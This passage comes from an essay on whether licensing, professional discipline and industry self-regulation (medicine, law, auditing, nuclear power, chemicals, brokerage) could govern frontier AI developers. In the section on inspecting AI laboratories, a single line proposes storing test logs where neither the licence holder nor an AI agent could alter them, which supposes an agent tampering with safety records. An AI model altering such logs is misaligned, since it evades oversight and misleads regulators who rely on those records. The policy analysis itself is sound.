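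These warnings are evidence that staff would use a right to refuse. They do not show how many would, since signing a letter with 1,300 others is much less risky than blocking a release alone.

### A name on every decision

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) starts with the person who approves a decision. It proposes that developers record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would name who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it, and would state whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The outcome would be added later. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary naming the person who decided but not those who objected, so that a junior employee could object without being penalized.

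They also want the challenger's pay and promotion not to depend on the decision going ahead. They compare the protection she needs to that of workers on Toyota's assembly line, any of whom may pull a cord to stop production without being punished.

A record like this would make it harder to replace someone who refuses. Her successor would know that the file contained a written warning and that anyone investigating an accident would see who had overridden it. The record would also help if the refusal proved mistaken, by showing what evidence she had at the time.

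Too much personal exposure could make people defensive, as when surgeons keep their death rates down by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who give this example, would therefore judge whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, and would not punish a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Even so, an executive could learn to write a plausible answer to every warning. The supervisor could detect this by counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this count more informative than the number of projects stopped.

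No developer has tested the complete scheme, and three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. Publishing decision-makers' names would be an easy first step, but the proposal rightly does not present it as a substitute for law, because a named executive can still approve a dangerous model if nobody has the power to stop it.

### Shares, secrecy and a handful of employers

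An AI researcher gets much of her pay in shares, often on condition that she stays for several years. If refusing an order puts shares worth another 10 at risk, the cost of refusing in the earlier example rises from 4 to 14, more than the expected benefit of 12. Shares also give her a financial reason to want a fast release, especially around a stock-market listing such as Anthropic's in November 2026.

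Employees who can sell their shares can be more independent of their employer. A researcher with enough money for life can afford to be dismissed, but a recent recruit may not be able to. The law could reduce this difference by entitling a licence holder dismissed for refusing an order in good faith to the shares she would have earned by staying. It could also bar people who approve dangerous decisions from receiving bonuses that depend on a release date.

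Secrecy can prevent an AI engineer from finding out whether other members of her profession would also refuse an order. A doctor can describe a case to colleagues elsewhere without naming the patient, but an engineer may be unable to describe a dangerous result without revealing trade secrets or helping someone to misuse the model. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, but it did not disclose the information, so outsiders cannot judge whether the public needed to know it.

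California's law would probably not have protected a disclosure to a private organisation, because it covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. There are good reasons not to let every employee send details of a dangerous model to anyone she trusts. A small panel of vetted outside experts could solve much of this problem by advising engineers, in confidence, whether the code required them to refuse. Without something like this panel, secrecy would make the duty ineffective in all but the most obvious cases.

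An engineer who defies one frontier developer has few others to work for, and they may all avoid someone with a reputation for refusing. However, few people have the skills to approve a frontier safety test, so the firm also has few replacements to choose from. Such a small group of licence holders could agree on common standards more easily than a million software engineers could. Refusing collectively might give them more power, but American labour law does not protect supervisors who organise, and many of the people who approve releases would probably count as supervisors.

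Competition between firms creates a second replacement problem. If one company's engineers block a model, a rival may release an equally dangerous one. Strümke and colleagues think licensing developers would solve this too, because no company could find people willing to do unethical work. That is too optimistic unless the licence applies wherever frontier models are built. In the example, if there is an 80 per cent chance that a foreign rival will cause the same harm anyway, the benefit of refusing falls from 12 to 2.4, which is less than the protected cost of 4.

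Competition from rivals matters less when the danger comes from one company's own failures, such as poor security or staff falsifying a test. A professional duty is therefore most likely to hold when it requires a few named people to refuse to take part in specific, checkable breaches, and when someone outside the firm protects their pay and reviews any attempt to overrule them. It would be a weak defence against a general race to build more powerful models, because individual engineers cannot end that race by refusing to sign off on their own company's work.

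## Disciplining members, and why states took powers back

An engineer is more likely to refuse to approve a worthless safety test if she expects that a colleague who approved it would lose his licence. In most American professions, fellow members decide who loses a licence, and their record is poor. Several governments, including the US government for auditors, have given some or all of this power to outsiders, usually after a scandal.

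### From complaint to appeal

A case against an American doctor usually begins when somebody, most often a patient, complains to the state medical board. A doctor who advises the board reads the complaint and judges whether it describes bad practice. If it does, investigators collect patients' files, interview witnesses and subpoena documents. Another doctor, or a panel made up mostly of doctors, then decides whether to bring charges. The board may instead send a private warning letter.

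After a charge, the lawyers usually negotiate a settlement for the board to approve. If they can't agree, a panel of board members holds a hearing that resembles a trial, except that the same people decide what happened, whether it broke the rules and what the penalty should be. In some states a judge hears the evidence first, but the board makes the final decision. The law treats a licence as property, so the board must give the doctor notice and a hearing, although it can suspend a doctor immediately in an emergency.

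The mildest public penalty is a reprimand. Probation lets the doctor keep working under conditions such as supervision. Suspension bars the doctor from practicing for a time, and revocation takes away the license, though American boards often let the doctor apply to get it back. A disciplined doctor can appeal to a court, which will defer to the board's findings of fact. The court can throw out a penalty but cannot make it harsher, so a board that fears being overruled has a reason to be lenient.

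Michael LaPaglia's case in Tennessee shows how badly a licensing board can handle discipline. In 2014 the state board put LaPaglia on probation after criminal charges for dealing prescription drugs from home, and took away his authority to prescribe controlled drugs. He then sold prescriptions in another doctor's name for $300 each, forging some of the signatures. After he pleaded guilty to two federal felonies, a panel of three met in July 2019 to decide whether he could practise again. The member who led the discussion was on his second day in the job, had received two hours' training, and thought LaPaglia had a good heart. Nobody told the panel about earlier disciplinary trouble in North Carolina, although the record was public. The panel gave LaPaglia his licence back with fewer restrictions than before.

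Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a Vanderbilt law professor, attended that hearing while researching *The Licensing Racket* (2025), her book about American licensing boards. According to a summary by Vanderbilt Law School, she argues that boards make little effort to discover misconduct and often protect the careers of plainly dangerous people.

### How often boards act

The consumer group Public Citizen ranks medical boards by how often they take serious action, defined as action that clearly affects a doctor's ability to practise, such as suspension. Oshel and Steinbrook, in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, found a national average of 0.81 serious actions a year for every 1,000 doctors. Of the 54 boards they ranked, Ohio had the highest rate, at 1.82, and neighbouring Indiana the lowest, at 0.17. If every board had matched Ohio in 2023, they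 would have taken 2,803 serious actions instead of 1,196.

The ranking of state medical boards assumes that doctors are equally likely to misbehave in every state, which is reasonable when the gap between states is this large. But its data depend on boards reporting to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database of discipline and malpractice payments. The ranking counts no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, while the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) lists 16 suspensions that year and three more that the board stayed. Some boards may therefore rank too low because of poor reporting.

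A comparison with hospitals is more convincing because it starts with doctors whose own colleagues had found a problem. By Oshel and Steinbrook's count, hospitals and similar bodies had restricted the work of 17,054 doctors for more than 30 days. Licensing boards had taken any action, even a reprimand, against only 51.8 per cent of them. Boards had acted against 54.1 per cent of the 933 doctors whom hospitals had judged an immediate threat to health or safety.

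Boards are also slow. The Florida medical board took an average of 434 days to resolve a case, according to one journalist's investigation. Tennessee's board took three years to act against a doctor whose prescribing had probably led to five overdose deaths in a single year. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that half of the roughly 2,400 American doctors whom boards had disciplined for sexual misconduct were still practising.

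Light penalties put some people at more risk than others, because employers can see the warning signs and avoid disciplined professionals, while prisoners, for example, cannot. *The Fallen Professional* (The Practice, 2026), an extract from Allensworth's book, describes how disciplined professionals lose their places at good hospitals and law firms and end up working for people with little choice. One in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons has a serious disciplinary record, about eight times the rate among the state's doctors generally. In Maine, court-appointed lawyers for poor defendants make up 15 per cent of the bar but more than a quarter of the lawyers who have faced major discipline in the past ten years.

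### Why boards are lenient

Most board members have full-time jobs in the occupation they regulate. In an interview with Freakonomics, Allensworth described them as taking a couple of days off a year to "moonlight as their own regulators". They get little training and work from vague laws that seldom specify which penalty suits which offence. Lawyers do know how to run a hearing, and some evidence suggests that they punish each other more severely than other professions do.

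Members' licence fees usually pay for the board, and the professionals who run it have an interest in keeping those fees low. A small budget pays for few investigators and makes quick settlements attractive. Law and Hansen (2009), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, compared boards between 1993 and 2003 and found that boards with more staff and boards organisationally independent of the state government disciplined doctors more often.

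Boards have few investigators, so they depend on complaints. For $2.50 a year per doctor, the Data Bank will alert a board within 24 hours of receiving a new report about one of its licensees, but Oshel and Steinbrook report that 32 boards had not enrolled a single doctor in 2023. Complaints also miss misconduct that suits the customer. The people who bought LaPaglia's prescriptions, for example, had no reason to report him.

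Sympathy is the hardest cause of lenient discipline to measure. A doctor on a board can easily imagine making the mistake a colleague is accused of, and is trained to see addiction as an illness. In 1980 the American Medical Association attributed misconduct to doctors being dated, disabled by drink or drugs, duped by patients, or dishonest. Education or treatment is the natural response to all but the dishonest. That response is often humane and correct, but boards have also ordered courses for people who knew they were breaking the rules.

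Adding a few outsiders may not help much. Law and Hansen found no effect of public oversight on how often boards disciplined doctors. But doctors dominated almost every American medical board in the years they studied, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if outsiders had the deciding vote, an arrangement Britain has tried.

### British medicine after Bristol and Shipman

For most of its history, the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers British doctors, was a body of doctors judging doctors. Two scandals badly damaged confidence in it. One was at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where a public inquiry found that 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, had collected figures on the deaths and warned senior colleagues for years. The GMC disciplined three doctors in 1998,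 long after the warnings.

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered about 250 patients. In 1976 he was convicted of forging prescriptions to feed his own addiction, and the General Medical Council (GMC) sent him a warning letter. It removed him from the register only after a court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2000. Even a stricter GMC might not have stopped him in 1976, since he appeared to be an addict who had accepted treatment. But the inquiry into the murders, led by the judge Janet Smith, found that the GMC tended to put fairness to doctors ahead of patient safety wherever its procedures left room for discretion.

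Parliament and the GMC then rebuilt the system in stages. Doctors no longer elect members of the council, and half its appointed members are lay people. The GMC still investigates complaints, but since 2012 the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service has decided the serious cases. A panel normally has a legally qualified chair, a doctor and a lay member, all paid and trained. It decides in turn whether the misconduct happened, whether the doctor is unfit to practise now, and what the sanction should be. Published guidance sets out which sanctions suit which conduct. Another body, the Professional Standards Authority, can appeal to the courts if a decision is too lenient.

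The British tribunals do seem stricter. In 2019 and 2020, 88 per cent of their cases against doctors ended in suspension or removal from the register. In Tennessee, 56 per cent of cases between 2016 and 2020 ended in a comparable way, even counting doctors who gave up their licences or retired. For sexual misconduct, the figures were 95 per cent in Britain and 67 per cent in Tennessee. Some of the gap probably arises because British officials settle minor cases before they reach a tribunal, whereas the Tennessee figures include reprimands that the doctor accepted. Harsher penalties also don't prove that patients are safer. Still, a panel with LaPaglia's record and written guidance to follow would have found it much harder to let him return.

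### Lawyers in England and Wales

Lawyers lost some of their powers because they handled complaints badly, though they had no scandal on Shipman's scale. The Law Society both represented and regulated solicitors, who do most legal work in England and Wales. Clients waited a long time for answers from an organisation that existed partly to defend the people they were complaining about. In 2004 David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the system for the government. He considered handing all regulation to a new state body, but recommended that the professions keep the daily work of regulation if they separated it from representing their members.

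The Legal Services Act 2007 largely followed this advice. The Law Society continued to represent solicitors but passed regulation to what became the Solicitors Regulation Authority, now run by a board with a lay majority. Barristers made a similar split. The Legal Services Board, which has a lay chair and a lay majority, oversees both regulators. Clients take complaints about poor service to an ombudsman, while the gravest cases against solicitors go to a separate tribunal. Two of the three tribunal members are usually solicitors, so the profession still has most of the votes when a solicitor's career is at stake, even though outsiders control the regulator.

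### American auditors after Enron

American accounting firms used to check each other's work. Just after Enron collapsed in December 2001, Deloitte & Touche published a favourable review of Arthur Andersen, the firm that had approved Enron's misleading accounts. Deloitte had a reason to be lenient, because another large firm would soon review it.

Congress replaced this arrangement in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its five members work full-time, and exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants. Fees on public companies and brokers provide most of its funding, so it does not depend on the auditors' goodwill. Most importantly, it inspects firms without waiting for complaints. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and examine the working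 papers of audits they select. They found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors often pick difficult audits, so these rates do not represent all audits, but hardly any of these deficiencies would have produced a complaint.

The board has less political protection than its design suggests. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the plan after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The board entered 2026 with a budget about 9 per cent smaller.

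### British Columbia's two reforms

British Columbia, Canada, has recently gone further than most governments in taking powers back from professions. Under its old system, 21 colleges regulated 25 health professions, and members of the profession held a majority on each college's board. A 2019 report by Harry Cayton, which began as an investigation of the dentists' college, found that colleges gave too little priority to patients' safety and were too secretive about complaints, according to Mondaq's *Health Professions And Occupations Act*.

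British Columbia's Health Professions and Occupations Act took effect on 1 April 2026. Six merged colleges still investigate complaints, but an independent tribunal hears the serious ones, according to Mondaq's *New Health Professions And Occupations Act In British Columbia*. A superintendent audits the colleges, can order them to fix their failings, and runs a merit-based process for appointing their boards. Gagnon (2026), in *New Health Professions And Occupations Act Is Coming Soon*, calls the office a regulator of regulators. Colleges must publish disciplinary decisions online. They can also restrict someone's practice during an investigation without hearing from them first, according to Mondaq's *What BC's New Health Professions And Occupations Act Means For You*. This may protect patients, but it could ruin a surgeon who turns out to be innocent.

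Lawyers have resisted more successfully. A 2024 law, the Legal Professions Act, would replace the Law Society of British Columbia with a single regulator for lawyers, notaries and paralegals. Lawyers elected by other lawyers hold about 80 per cent of the seats on the Law Society's board but would be a minority on the new one. The society and a group of trial lawyers sued, but Chief Justice Skolrood of the province's Supreme Court upheld the law on 29 April 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Law that replaces Law Society of BC, diminishes bar’s self-regulation is constitutional*). He accepted that the constitution protects an independent bar but held that it does not require lawyers to govern themselves. He also noted that the government had offered no clear rationale for such a large change.

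The government that passed the law then lost power to the Conservative Party, which won a majority in October after promising to repeal it (Mach, 2026, *BC Conservatives’ promise to repeal Legal Professions Act*). In early November the law was still not fully in force, nobody knew when the repeal would come, and the court of appeal had postponed its hearing until early 2027 (So, 2026, *CBABC invites dialogue with new BC government on Legal Professions Act*). The health law could also change, since the new government plans a review of health care (MacLeod, 2026, *Doerkson’s Mandate Letters Aim to Reverse NDP’s Actions*).

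The health reform had a published account of what had gone wrong, but the legal reform had much less of one, which made it easier for lawyers to present the legal change as political interference. A government that withholds or removes disciplinary powers from AI developers' staff should be able to explain which failures it is trying to prevent.

### In defence of peer judgement

The best argument for letting professions discipline their own members is that outsiders may not understand the work. Cruess and Cruess think self-regulation has done well at accrediting medical schools and licensing new doctors, but worse at dealing with bad doctors and conflicts of interest. They still prefer it to outside control, because the average citizen would struggle to follow complex medical knowledge without long training. This matters in disciplinary cases, where hindsight can make a reasonable decision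 that ended badly look negligent.

Harsh discipline can discourage professionals from admitting mistakes. Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a trainee doctor on an understaffed British hospital ward in 2011 when a six-year-old boy died after serious errors in his care. A court convicted her of manslaughter. A medical tribunal heard how badly the hospital had been functioning that day and suspended her for a year, but the General Medical Council thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2018, but by then many doctors had said they would stop writing honest notes about their own mistakes. Losing that candour would do at least as much harm in AI, where safety depends on people reporting results that embarrass them.

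Outside regulators have also missed serious misconduct, and some of their staff have committed it. In 2023 more than £60 million of clients' money disappeared from the English law firm Axiom Ince. A review for the Legal Services Board found that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had not acted adequately on the information it had. Between 2015 and 2017, some current and former staff of the American audit board gave the accounting firm KPMG secret lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. The leakers included people KPMG had hired from the board and people who hoped KPMG would hire them.

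Lawyers also argue for self-regulation on the grounds that they must sometimes oppose the state. The Law Society of BC's *Law Society appeals decision on Legal Professions Act legislation* warns that outside control threatens the public's right to impartial legal advice. This argument only partly applies to AI engineers, because they do not represent people against the government. But the government is a customer of AI firms and may want a model released quickly. An engineer who blocked a military contract should not have to face a tribunal that the defence department can influence.

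These failures do not justify giving the final decision to colleagues, because experts can explain the work as witnesses, or as a minority on the panel, without controlling the result. The defence also offers little support for the typical American board, whose members often lack both the time to study a case and the training to run one.

### What the reformed systems share

| | Who governs the regulator | Who decides serious cases | Who can correct the regulator | What the public sees |
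|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the UK | Appointed council, half of it lay | Separate tribunal, usually one doctor out of three | Professional Standards Authority; courts | Most hearings; decisions |
| Solicitors in England and Wales | Appointed board with a lay majority | Separate tribunal, usually two solicitors out of three | Legal Services Board; courts | Most hearings; decisions |
| Auditors of US public companies | Five members appointed by the SEC, two of them accountants | The board itself | SEC; courts | Final penalties, but hearings are usually private |
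| Health professionals in British Columbia | Appointed boards, half of them public members | Separate tribunal | Superintendent; courts | Hearings; decisions |

All four replaced election by the profession, or control by its associations, with appointment. A member elected by colleagues may lose the seat by treating them strictly. But a minister can appoint friends, so Britain's published criteria and open competition are worth copying.

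Three of the four also separate the people who bring a case from those who decide it. This protects both the accused and the public, and makes written rules more likely, since a regulator has to tell an outside tribunal what it considers a breach. Publishing decisions lets employers learn whom to avoid and critics check whether similar cases get similar penalties.

Nobody has shown how much each safeguard contributes. The evidence for more staff and better information is at least as good as the evidence for lay majorities. A lay panel would have done no better in LaPaglia's case without the file from North Carolina.

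### Finding misconduct inside an AI laboratory

Sharma's tribunals for AI engineers would hear complaints from colleagues and the public. The public could report a product that visibly fails, but would rarely know that somebody had falsified a safety test or deployed an AI agent with too much access. Nobody outside would learn of the lapse if the model caused no harm, and a complaint made after the model had helped someone commit a terrible crime would be too late to prevent it.

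Shipman's patients could not complain either, and most of their relatives trusted him. In March 1998 a doctor at a neighbouring surgery told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated and found nothing, and Shipman killed three more people. A crudely forged will finally exposed him. Statisticians later estimated that routine monitoring of death rates could have raised an alarm more than ten years earlier. At Bristol, too, the figures contained evidence of the problem long before anyone in authority acted on it.

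An AI regulator therefore needs something closer to audit inspection than to a complaints office. Inspectors could compare a signed safety report with the raw test logs, look for bad results the report left out, and repeat some of the tests. If they choose one report in ten at random and always recognise a falsified one when they examine it, someone who falsifies four reports has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or roughly 34 per cent, chance of getting caught. If they examine half the reports, the chance rises to about 94 per cent. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could check every major release and sample only smaller decisions, such as weakening a safeguard. The developer would have to store its logs where neither the licence holder nor an AI agent could alter them.

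Oshel and Steinbrook describe hospitals that let doctors resign just before an investigation begins, so that there is nothing to report to the Data Bank. Three Dallas hospitals learned that a neurosurgeon, Christopher Duntsch, was maiming patients, and asked him to leave. An AI developer might likewise prefer a quiet resignation to an investigation that exposes its own security. The law could require developers to tell the regulator whenever a licence holder leaves during an inquiry or within, say, six months of a serious incident. Other developers should have to check the register before giving that person authority over a dangerous decision. Otherwise, someone with a bad record could get a job at the firm with the weakest safety culture, much as some disciplined doctors end up working in prisons.

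Colleagues will know things that logs don't record, such as why a team stopped a test early. Their reports should go to the regulator's investigators, not to a committee of people from the same few companies. The field is so small that an expert on the disciplinary panel may be a friend, rival or former manager of the accused, or own shares in the firm. The panel's technical member could therefore come from a university or a government testing body, hold no shares in any frontier developer, and sit with a lawyer and a lay member. The panel's published decisions should name the breach and explain the penalty, but could leave out details that would help someone misuse a model.

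Sanctions guidance would have to treat dishonesty and error very differently. An engineer who deliberately hid a dangerous test result could normally lose the licence, while one who missed a subtle flaw but reported it promptly after finding it might face nothing worse than retraining. If inspectors find the same omission in reports by several people at one company, they should also ask who taught those people to write reports that way. Striking off only the engineers would leave that person in charge, so the inspectors need power to open a case against the firm.

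## How well industries have policed their own firms

Even a regulator with the power to open a case against an AI developer would need to find out what happens inside the company, and the people best able to judge that often work for its competitors. Some industries have inspected and disciplined their own firms, usually through a body the firms pay for, with very mixed results.

### Why competitors might police each other

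Companies have a reason to care about a rival's safety when an accident there would hurt them too. The public often cannot tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so a disaster at one plant can damage every company's reputation and bring stricter laws for all. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that associations have acted as regulators only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

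Firms may share an interest in safety and still not act on it. Suppose an industry has five firms, and an accident at any one of them would cost each of the five 100. A safety programme costs a firm 3 and cuts its own chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. The programme would save the firm an expected 100 × 0.02 = 2, which is less than it costs, so the firm doesn't adopt it. But if all five adopt it, each saves about 10 and spends 3. Each firm would like to benefit from the others' good reputation without paying for safety itself.

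In this invented example, a penalty of slightly more than 1 would change each firm's decision if it were sure to be imposed. If inspectors caught only half the firms that skipped the programme, the penalty would have to exceed 2. A dominant firm might need no penalty, because if an accident anywhere would cost it 200, it would save 4 by adopting the programme alone. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox similarly argue that large chemical companies such as DuPont may act even if others free-ride, because they have so much at stake in the industry's reputation.

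Voluntary schemes also attract firms with poor records, because membership makes these firms look like everyone else. After an accident, such a firm can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, and it works as long as outsiders cannot check what members do. More hopeful scholars expect executives to fear embarrassment in front of their peers, absorb the industry's values and learn better methods at its meetings, even if nobody can punish them.

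### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. They feared that another accident could end the whole industry. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how this shared danger helped transform reactor safety. The companies also had a direct financial stake in each other's plants. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires each operator to help pay for a serious accident at any American plant, and an operator's share can now exceed $150 million per reactor. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made operators realise they were one another's insurers.

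The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) described its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in May 2026. INPO makes a major visit to each plant about every two years. For a full review, 18 to 25 experts, some on loan from other power companies, watch the staff at work and see how operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and gives the company's chief executive the results in person.

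At INPO's annual conference, chief executives also attend a closed session that ranks their plants' performance from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his nuclear station but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

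INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. If a member ignores its advice, INPO can go to the member's board and eventually suspend the member. The scores also affect what members pay for insurance, and members allow their mutual insurer to read the reports. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would be almost impossible to insure. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, but if it discovers a breach of federal rules that the company has not reported, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

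Private pressure from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) did not always work. For years INPO criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment of its senior management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO understood the problem better than the owner's board did, but the company's leadership changed only after the government had closed the plant.

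American reactors now run far more reliably than they did in 1979. By INPO's account, the typical plant can produce more than 93 per cent of its possible output, and unplanned shutdowns are much rarer. INPO can't take all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Outsiders cannot see INPO's scores for each plant, so they cannot check whether low-scoring plants had more accidents. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time. INPO introduced special inspections for this kind of damage the following year.

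The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has done the most to fix the failure to pass on warnings before the Three Mile Island accident. Members must now share information about the most urgent events within six working days. INPO analyses these events, and members must act on the recommendations in its two most serious grades of report.

Nuclear operators had two advantages that many industries lack. Most of them were regional monopolies in 1979, so they could help each other without losing customers. Well-run plants are also safer and usually produce more electricity, so good advice from INPO often paid for itself.

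### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

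Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to have programmes for reducing waste, for example, but set no target for how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

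King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the amount they would expect for its size and type of production. They combined the factory results for each company and tracked the companies from 1987 to 1996.

Large, well-known companies were more likely to be members, but so were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half, but after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Members were improving no faster than before, while non-members had sped up. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have sped up because the programme drew public attention to them.

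King and Lenox's study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress in cutting emissions, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make their progress look slower than it was.

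The study did not cover accidents, but Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that Responsible Care reduced them at members' plants. This makes sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own property and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. An AI developer may similarly take more care to stop thieves from copying its models than to stop customers from misusing them.

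The association changed the programme in the mid-2000s. Members now have to hire outside auditors to certify their management systems, and they publish more information about their performance. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. Certification makes it harder for a company to adopt the codes only on paper. But auditors mainly check that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, which it can do without polluting less. The emissions study ended a decade too early to show whether certification helped.

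### FINRA and the brokers who come back

American stockbrokers pay for their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). This private, not-for-profit organisation oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals. Firms that sell securities to the public have to join. FINRA writes rules, sets entry examinations, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

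The SEC once had a smaller role. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door", as quoted by the Cato Institute. Congress gave the SEC much more control over self-regulators in 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in their work. In 1994 two economists reported that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. FINRA's predecessor, the dealers' own regulator, had not stopped them. Thomas (2026) recounts in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the SEC then required more diversity on governing boards, including seats for the public. Most of FINRA's directors must now be independent of the industry.

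FINRA had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Most of this comes from fees on its members, which rise with their income and trading volume. FINRA can therefore hire specialists without asking Congress for money, but its members may expect something in return. In 2025 it gave them $150 million in rebates and offered its staff voluntary buyouts.

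FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations that year, equivalent to about 30 per cent of its members, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a particular concern. It barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. In 2020 it had barred 246 people and suspended 375, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. Fewer penalties could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA has become more lenient, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

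Some critics are convinced that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. A consultancy that advises securities litigation firms identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

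*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) provides the most detailed evidence on brokers' conduct. The study covered about 1.2 million financial advisers in FINRA's public database between 2005 and 2015, and counted only events that strongly suggested wrongdoing, such as criminal offences and complaints resolved in the customer's favour. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and between a quarter and a third of them were repeat offenders.

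Employers were fairly strict with financial advisers who committed misconduct. About half of these advisers had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. But 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Together, these figures imply that roughly seven in ten offenders were still advising customers about a year later.

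Advisers dismissed for misconduct tended to move to firms that employed more people with misconduct records and were less likely to dismiss advisers for repeated misconduct. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Misconduct was also more common in places with many elderly or less educated residents. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who do not know that they can check an adviser's record.

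The study shows that compulsory membership and public records achieve much less if the regulator lets most known offenders keep working. It does not show that brokers would behave better without FINRA. It had no unsupervised brokers for comparison, and nobody could have counted the offenders without FINRA's database.

### Electricity companies and voluntary standards

Electricity companies relied on voluntary standards for decades. After a major blackout in 1965, they set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write rules for keeping the grid stable. In August 2003, overgrown trees and faulty alarm software in Ohio helped start a blackout that cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken several of the voluntary rules. Congress responded in 2005 with a law that made reliability standards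 compulsory, and since 2007 NERC, supervised by a federal agency, has been able to fine companies that break them.

NERC still left some important precautions to the companies. After a freeze disabled power plants in Texas in 2011, NERC issued voluntary guidance on preparing for cold weather. Many companies did not prepare well enough. In February 2021 another freeze shut down a large part of the state's generating capacity, and more than 200 people died in the storm and the blackouts.

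### How frontier AI compares

Four industries are too few to prove what makes self-regulation work, especially because the most successful one also had a strict government regulator. But they suggest some conditions that matter.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care before certification | Stockbrokers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's failure hurts the others | Yes, in reputation and in money | Yes, in reputation | Less so, since customers can move to another firm | Partly, mainly through the threat of regulation |
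| All the dangerous firms belong | Yes, within the United States | No | Yes, by law | No |
| Inspectors see what firms actually do | Yes | No | Yes, for some firms each year | Not through an industry body |
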